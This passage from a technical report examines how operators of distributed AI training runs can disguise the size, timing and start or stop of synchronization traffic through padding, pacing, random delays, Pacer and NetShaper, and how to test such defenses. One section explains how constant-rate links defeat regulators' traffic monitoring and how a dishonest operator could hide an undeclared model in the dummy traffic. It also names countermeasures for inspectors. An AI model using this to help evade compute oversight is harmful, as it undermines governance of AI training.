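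The rate also limits how much real data the link can carry. For two sites, this gives an upper bound on the parameter count divided by the synchronization interval:

parameters ÷ H ≤ rate × step duration ÷ bits per parameter.

At 40 Gb/s, with 10-second steps and 16 bits per parameter, the parameter count divided by H can be at most 25 billion. The true value in the running example is 400 billion ÷ 24, or 16.7 billion. An observer who knew that H was 24 could conclude that the model has no more than 600 billion parameters. With H = 500, the limit would be 12.5 trillion. The observer also has to guess the number format and the step duration, which the traffic's timing might have revealed if the rate were not constant. There is no lower bound, since the link could be sending only dummy packets.

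The bound becomes an estimate if the observer knows how the operator chose the rate. If the operator always set its links to 1.5 times the average load, an observer could divide 40 Gb/s by 1.5 to get the run's true average. A standard rate for every link, such as 100 Gb/s, would reveal less.

Some traffic can remain outside the constant stream. Senetas advises operators to set the stream below 100% of the bandwidth to leave room for management messages and new encryption keys. Its devices can also let certain control messages through unencrypted if a carrier needs them, but this is off by default. IP-TFS packets have a congestion-reporting field that IPsec does not protect. Hopps recommends leaving this reporting off by default because it could leak information.

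Someone with access to a machine at each site could measure the load from inside. Meier and colleagues point out that such an attacker can send their own packets through the protected link and watch for delays and losses. When a synchronization fills the link, the attacker's packets wait, even though nothing changes on the fiber outside. The operator can prevent this by giving training traffic its own link, or detect it by looking for machines that send unusual amounts of data.

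### Constant rates and outside verification

A constant-rate link hides a training run from inspectors as effectively as from spies. It would defeat the traffic monitoring that Kryś and colleagues suggested for runs split among several cloud providers, because a regulator could see that the clusters were connected but not whether they were training a model.

An agreement could limit the rate of the link, but this would restrict training only weakly. A 40 Gb/s limit would prevent the sites in the running example from synchronizing at every step, which takes at least 640 Gb/s. They could still train the same model under that limit by using the streamed schedule.

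A dishonest operator could also replace dummy packets with real data. In the streamed schedule, dummy packets take up 13.3 Gb/s, which is exactly enough to synchronize a second, undeclared model of 200 billion parameters on the same schedule. The traffic on the fiber would look the same.

An inspector could avoid this problem by recording the traffic on the data center's side of the gateway, before the gateway adds the padding. The hashing device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would sit there, so a constant rate on the fiber would not interfere with it. The inspector would also have to make sure that all traffic entering the gateway passed the device. The operator would have to accept that the inspector could record the rhythm that the padding is meant to hide.

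## Partial measures and how to test them

An operator that synchronizes in bursts may not want to fill a 1.6-terabit link with dummy packets constantly. It can instead disguise only the sizes or the times of its exchanges, which requires far less extra traffic. How long the disguise lasts depends mainly on whether it is the same in every round. A training run has thousands of rounds, so an observer can average out most random variation between them.

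### Rounding every exchange up to a fixed size

In the running example with H = 24, each site could pad its 800 GB update with 200 GB of dummy data, so that every round carries exactly 1,000 GB. This increases traffic by 25% and lengthens each burst from 4 seconds to 5. An observer then learns no more about the update's size from a thousand rounds than from one.

An observer who doesn't know about the padding and assumes 2 bytes per parameter would estimate 500 billion parameters instead of 400 billion. One who knows that the operator rounds up to a multiple of 500 GB can conclude that the update is between 500 and 1,000 GB. If the observer also doesn't know the number format, which could use anywhere from half a byte to 4 bytes per parameter, the model could have between 125 billion and 2 trillion parameters. This is a sixteenfold range, compared with an eightfold range without padding.

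Rounding doesn't hide timing, because the bursts still come every 240 seconds and stop when the run stops. It also doesn't hide large changes in volume. If a third site joined, the update traffic would grow to 1,067 GB, and the observer would see the bursts jump from 1,000 to 1,500 GB.

The rounding unit has to be large compared with the differences the operator wants to hide. *Metadata privacy and obliviousness in distributed learning via a bulletin board* (Purim, Oliveira and de Souza, 2026) describes a small training system whose messages were padded to a multiple of 1,024 bytes. The padding added about 2,800 bytes, or 1.4%, to the 197,000 bytes of model data in each step. The same unit would add at most 1,023 bytes to an 800 GB update and hide nothing useful.

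Rounding adds the least traffic when the schedule is streamed. If fragments are made of separate tensors, each is either 32.8 or 33.3 GB. Padding them all to the larger size adds less than 1% to the traffic and hides the difference that could reveal the model's width. It also removes the sequence of sizes that repeats every 24 fragments, so the observer can no longer see where a round begins. If fragments are made of whole layers, the same padding would add about 12%.

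An operator with several models could look for the set of padded sizes that hides the most within a fixed budget. *Near-Optimal Constrained Padding for Object Retrievals with Dependencies* (2024) presents an algorithm for a similar problem with file downloads. The algorithm limits how much the padded sizes reveal about the files, while keeping each padded file within a chosen multiple of its original size.

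### Random padding and random delays

Random padding looks more confusing than a fixed size but protects less. Suppose each 800 GB round gets a random amount of padding, with every value from 0 to 400 GB equally likely. The average cost is again 25%. A single round of, say, 1,050 GB tells the observer only that the update is between 650 and 1,050 GB. But some rounds get very little padding, and the observer can simply take the smallest. With n rounds, the smallest exceeds the true size by an average of

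400 GB ÷ (n + 1).

A day has 360 rounds, so the observer's estimate would typically be about 1 GB too high. The observer doesn't need to know how much padding the operator uses, as long as the padding is sometimes close to zero.

Random delays have the same weakness. Suppose bursts are planned exactly 240 seconds apart, but each leaves at a random time up to 30 seconds before or after its planned time. The observer can estimate the planned interval by dividing the time between the first and last bursts by the number of intervals. The random shifts in those two bursts typically change the total time by about 25 seconds, but a day of bursts contains 359 intervals, so the estimate is typically off by only about 0.07 seconds.

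| Length of recording | Excess of the smallest round | Error in the mean interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (15 rounds) | 25 GB | 1.7 seconds |
| 1 day (360 rounds) | 1.1 GB | 0.07 seconds |
| 30 days (10,800 rounds) | 0.04 GB | 0.002 seconds |

An observer who fits a straight line through all 360 burst times, instead of using only the first and last, would reduce the day's error to about 0.01 seconds.

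These figures assume that the delays don't accumulate. The software can't send an update before it exists, so it would have to plan each burst for 30 seconds after the update is ready and send it up to 30 seconds before or after that time. If training continues meanwhile, the sites may apply an update six steps late, three times the overlap in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments. If the chips wait instead, each delay pushes back all later bursts, and the average round lengthens by 30 seconds, or about 12%. The observer could then look for the shortest interval of the day, which would typically be within 0.2 seconds of the interval without delays.

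Random delays hide some of the finer timing. With a 60-second window, the 10-second step rate disappears from a periodogram, but the peak for the 240-second round keeps 90% of its strength. Even this protection is limited in a streamed schedule. If one fragment leaves at every step, an observer can count 8,640 fragments in a day and calculate an average spacing of 10 seconds.

An operator that wants an unpredictable burst size can draw the padding at random once and use the same amount in every round. If the draw is 230 GB, every burst carries 1,030 GB, and averaging the bursts doesn't help the observer. The operator must keep the same amount after a crash, because each new draw would give the observer another sample.

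### Pacing and mixing with other traffic

Pacing spreads each exchange over the available time and adds no traffic. In the streamed schedule, it makes the traffic nearly flat, which hides fragment sizes and the boundaries between steps. The observer can still measure the average rate and see when the run starts, stops or changes its interval. Pacing also leaves the software less time to wait for slow machines.

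The software has to spread each fragment over almost exactly one training step. If a step lasts 10 seconds and the software finishes sending after 9.5, the link is silent for the last half second of every step, and an observer who takes ten readings a second can see the gaps. Dummy packets could fill them and would make up only 5% of the traffic. But if the operator keeps sending dummy packets when training stops, it is again paying for a constant-rate link.

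Mixing the run with other traffic takes no extra bandwidth if that traffic already exists, and it works best for a paced run. If the run isn't paced, the observer can use averaging here too. Suppose each fragment travels at 40 Gb/s for 6.7 seconds, followed by 3.3 seconds of silence, and the other traffic in the tunnel varies randomly by about 100 Gb/s from second to second. In a single step, this variation hides the 40 Gb/s pattern, but the observer can cut the recording into 10-second pieces and average them. The variation shrinks to 10 Gb/s after 100 steps, or 17 minutes, and to about 1 Gb/s after a day. The other traffic would hide the pattern for longer only if it had a similar rhythm.

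Recent systems can change the traffic's appearance with much less overhead than full padding, but they are designed to hide other kinds of information. *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Securitas, a system that splits some packets and inserts others. It reduced the accuracy of attacks that infer users' activities by up to 95.89%, used about 43 times less bandwidth than earlier defenses and added 0.15 seconds to web page loading time. Splitting packets might confuse a classifier that relies on packet sizes, but it would not disguise an 800 GB burst every 240 seconds, because the observer can add up the pieces.

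### Pacer: schedules that do not depend on the secret

Traffic can vary over time without revealing anything, as long as the variation doesn't depend on the secret. *Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, 2019) used this principle to protect cloud servers from other customers who share the same network. Pacer sends packets of one size on a schedule. If a packet is due and the server has no data ready, it sends a dummy packet.

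The server's operator groups content using only information it is willing to reveal, such as a video's resolution. All items in a group use the same schedule, which has to be long enough for the largest. An observer can learn the group but not the item. The choice of groups matters more than the amount of padding. In the later version, published at USENIX Security in 2022, Mehta and colleagues tested simpler methods on 6,879 medical web pages. Rounding sizes up to multiples of 100 left 219 pages with a size that no other page had, so an observer could identify them immediately. Pacer could put at least 2,206 pages in every group, but this more than doubled the average traffic.

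Pacer's own delays could also reveal information, since a busy server might take longer to prepare a packet. The researchers measured the longest such delay, set a limit of 35 microseconds and made the software wait until that time had passed before sending. It sends packets in batches every 120 microseconds to avoid waiting separately for each one. The researchers proved, for a formal model of the system, that an observer can learn nothing about the secrets from the traffic. The proof assumes that the operator chose the groups without using secret information and that real delays never exceed the limits.

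For a medical website, this protection cut the maximum number of requests the server could handle by 14.4% and made responses 10 to 18 times slower. Videos still played without interruption. The prototype reached 7.67 Gb/s, far below the example link's speed.

The same principle could protect a training run with moderate overhead. Suppose each site in the example sends exactly 1,000 GB every 300 seconds, whether or not it has an update. The operator raises H from 24 to 28, so each round takes 280 seconds of training and 5 seconds of transfer, leaving 15 seconds to spare. If an update isn't ready in time, the site sends 1,000 GB of dummy data and holds the update for the next burst. The site does the same after a crash.

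An observer would see a burst every five minutes but could not tell from it how long a step takes, how many steps are in a round or whether the run has stopped. The average traffic would be 26.7 Gb/s, the same as without protection, because the larger bursts are less frequent. In normal operation, each site would send about 58 terabytes of dummy data a day instead of the 17 petabytes needed to fill the link. The chips would sit idle about 5% more of the time, and the longer interval might slightly reduce the model's quality. Checkpoints and recoveries would have to fit into the same bursts. No one appears to have tested such a timetable for training.

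### NetShaper: a limit on what the traffic reveals

*NetShaper* takes a different approach, in which the traffic may depend on the secret but only to a limited degree. The limit comes from differential privacy, a technique that researchers originally developed to publish statistics from databases without revealing individual records. A random procedure M is differentially private if, for any two neighboring inputs d and d′ and any set of results R,

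P[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ.

Here, M turns the real traffic into what appears on the link, and R is any set of recordings that an observer might obtain. Two streams are neighbors if the amounts of data they send differ by at most a chosen total, Δ, within any time window of a chosen length. The privacy loss, ε, limits how much more likely a recording can be under one stream than under the other. A small allowance, δ, covers cases where that limit fails.

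Assuming an observer initially considers two neighboring streams equally likely and δ is negligible, no recording can help the observer tell them apart when ε = 0. When ε = 1, one recording can raise the observer's confidence from 50% to at most 73%. These limits apply to every possible classifier.

NetShaper works in short intervals. Its gateway collects data in a queue, measures the length of the queue at the end of each interval and adds a random number to the measurement. The result is the number of bytes it sends. If that is more than the queue holds, the gateway adds dummy data, and if it is less, some real data waits. The gateway discards data that has waited longer than the window, because otherwise the difference between two streams could build up in the queue. The random number comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation

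σ = (Δ ÷ ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ)).

NetShaper needs less extra bandwidth per user as more users share its gateway, because they also share the random padding. In tests with video and web traffic, it needed about a thousandth of the extra bandwidth of a constant-rate system built for 1,000 users.

But each new measurement gives the observer more information, so the guarantee weakens over time. The researchers started with a privacy loss of 1 for a five-second window and measured the queue every second. The total loss was 8.92 after a five-minute video and 38.8 after an hour. A loss of 8.92 allows an observer to become at most 99.99% certain which of two neighboring streams is the real one, though a real attack might achieve much less.

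A training run is especially hard to protect this way because the secret is the same in every round. Suppose the operator wants to hide a difference of 200 GB between two possible update sizes, with ε = 1 and δ equal to one in a million. For a single round, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1,060 GB. For the same protection over a day of 360 rounds, the standard deviation has to grow by a factor of the square root of 360, to about 20,000 GB per round, or 25 times the real update. For 30 days it would be about 110,000 GB, more than twice what the link can carry in 240 seconds. A fixed size or timetable avoids this problem because later rounds give the observer no new information.

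### Testing a defense before relying on it

An operator can test any of these measures by recording traffic from two configurations that should look alike and checking whether a classifier can tell them apart. The configurations should differ in only one respect.

| Configurations to compare | What a visible difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| Updates of 700 GB and 800 GB | model size |
| H = 24 and H = 28 | synchronization interval |
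| A running model and a stopped one | start and end of the run |
| Normal rounds and the recovery of a failed site | crashes |
| Hourly checkpoints on and off | checkpoint schedule |

Rounding to 1,000 GB should pass the first test but would fail the third. The fixed timetable is meant to pass all five.

The operator should record on the outer side of the gateway, where an observer could sit. The operator should also switch between the two configurations in random order, because otherwise the classifier may learn to recognize the time of day or some other condition that differed between the recordings. The pieces of one recording must all go into the training data or all into the test data, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognizing the session.

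The operator then trains several classifiers. FLARE and FLINT offer starting points, but Shuvo and colleagues designed FLARE for windows of 250 to 300 seconds, which contain only one or two rounds of the running example. The operator should therefore add measurements that improve with longer observation, such as the smallest round, the average interval and the peaks of a periodogram.

Each classifier also needs testing on unprotected traffic to show that it can detect a difference when one exists. Mehta and colleagues tested Pacer by streaming four videos 40 times each. Their classifier was right more than 99% of the time on unprotected traffic, but only 25% of the time on protected traffic, which is no better than guessing.

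To judge a score, the operator has to know how well guessing would score. With two configurations and 100 test recordings, a classifier that guesses will get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score of 59 suggests that the defense leaks. A lower score doesn't rule out a small leak, because a classifier whose true accuracy is 55% would score below 59 in about three out of four such tests. With 1,000 recordings and a threshold of 527, the test would detect that leak about 93% of the time.

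The operator should repeat the test with longer recordings, because a defense that passes on a short recording can fail on a longer one. Suppose the defense adds up to 400 GB of random padding to updates that are either 800 GB or 850 GB. From one round, the best possible classifier would identify the size correctly 56% of the time, which is easy to mistake for guessing. After an hour it would be right 93% of the time, and after a day practically always. Accuracy that rises with the length of the recording is a typical sign that a defense is failing. The operator can then remove one measurement at a time from the classifier's input to find which one reveals the secret.

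A hundred day-long recordings would take more than three months to make. NetShaper saved time by recording unprotected traffic once and simulating how the defense would have changed it, which produced 4,000 simulated recordings of protected traffic for each setting. An operator could do the same for a training link, but would still need some real recordings because a simulation can't reveal faults in the real equipment.

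Starts, stops and failures need separate tests because they are rare in ordinary recordings. The operator can repeatedly stop the run, shut down the machines at one site, and restore a checkpoint. A defense that works in normal rounds may fail if the gateway runs out of data or a recovery needs more capacity than the schedule allows.

Any change to the training software or the gateway requires a new test with newly trained classifiers. An update might alter the order of the fragments or add a new kind of message outside the protected stream. An old classifier could then fail because the traffic has changed, and the operator might mistake this failure for protection. Cherubin suggests a way for attackers to detect such changes, which testers could also use. Instead of a single guess, the classifier returns all the answers that are plausible at a chosen error rate. If the number of plausible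 answers changes, the classifier may need retraining. This number also helps in judging a defense, because narrowing eight possible model sizes to two reveals a lot even if the classifier's best guess is often wrong.

Passing a test shows only that a defense resists the classifiers used in that test. *NetShaper* trained two classifiers to recognize 100 videos from unprotected traffic. One, which had been among the best available, was right only 1% of the time, no better than guessing. The other, a new design, was right more than 99% of the time on the same recordings. An operator that had used only the first would have concluded that unprotected traffic was safe.

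The researchers' better classifier also failed against NetShaper at settings where ε was between 200 and about 1,000, although they consider even 200 too high for a meaningful guarantee. A future classifier might succeed at those settings, and an observer could use it years later on traffic recorded today.
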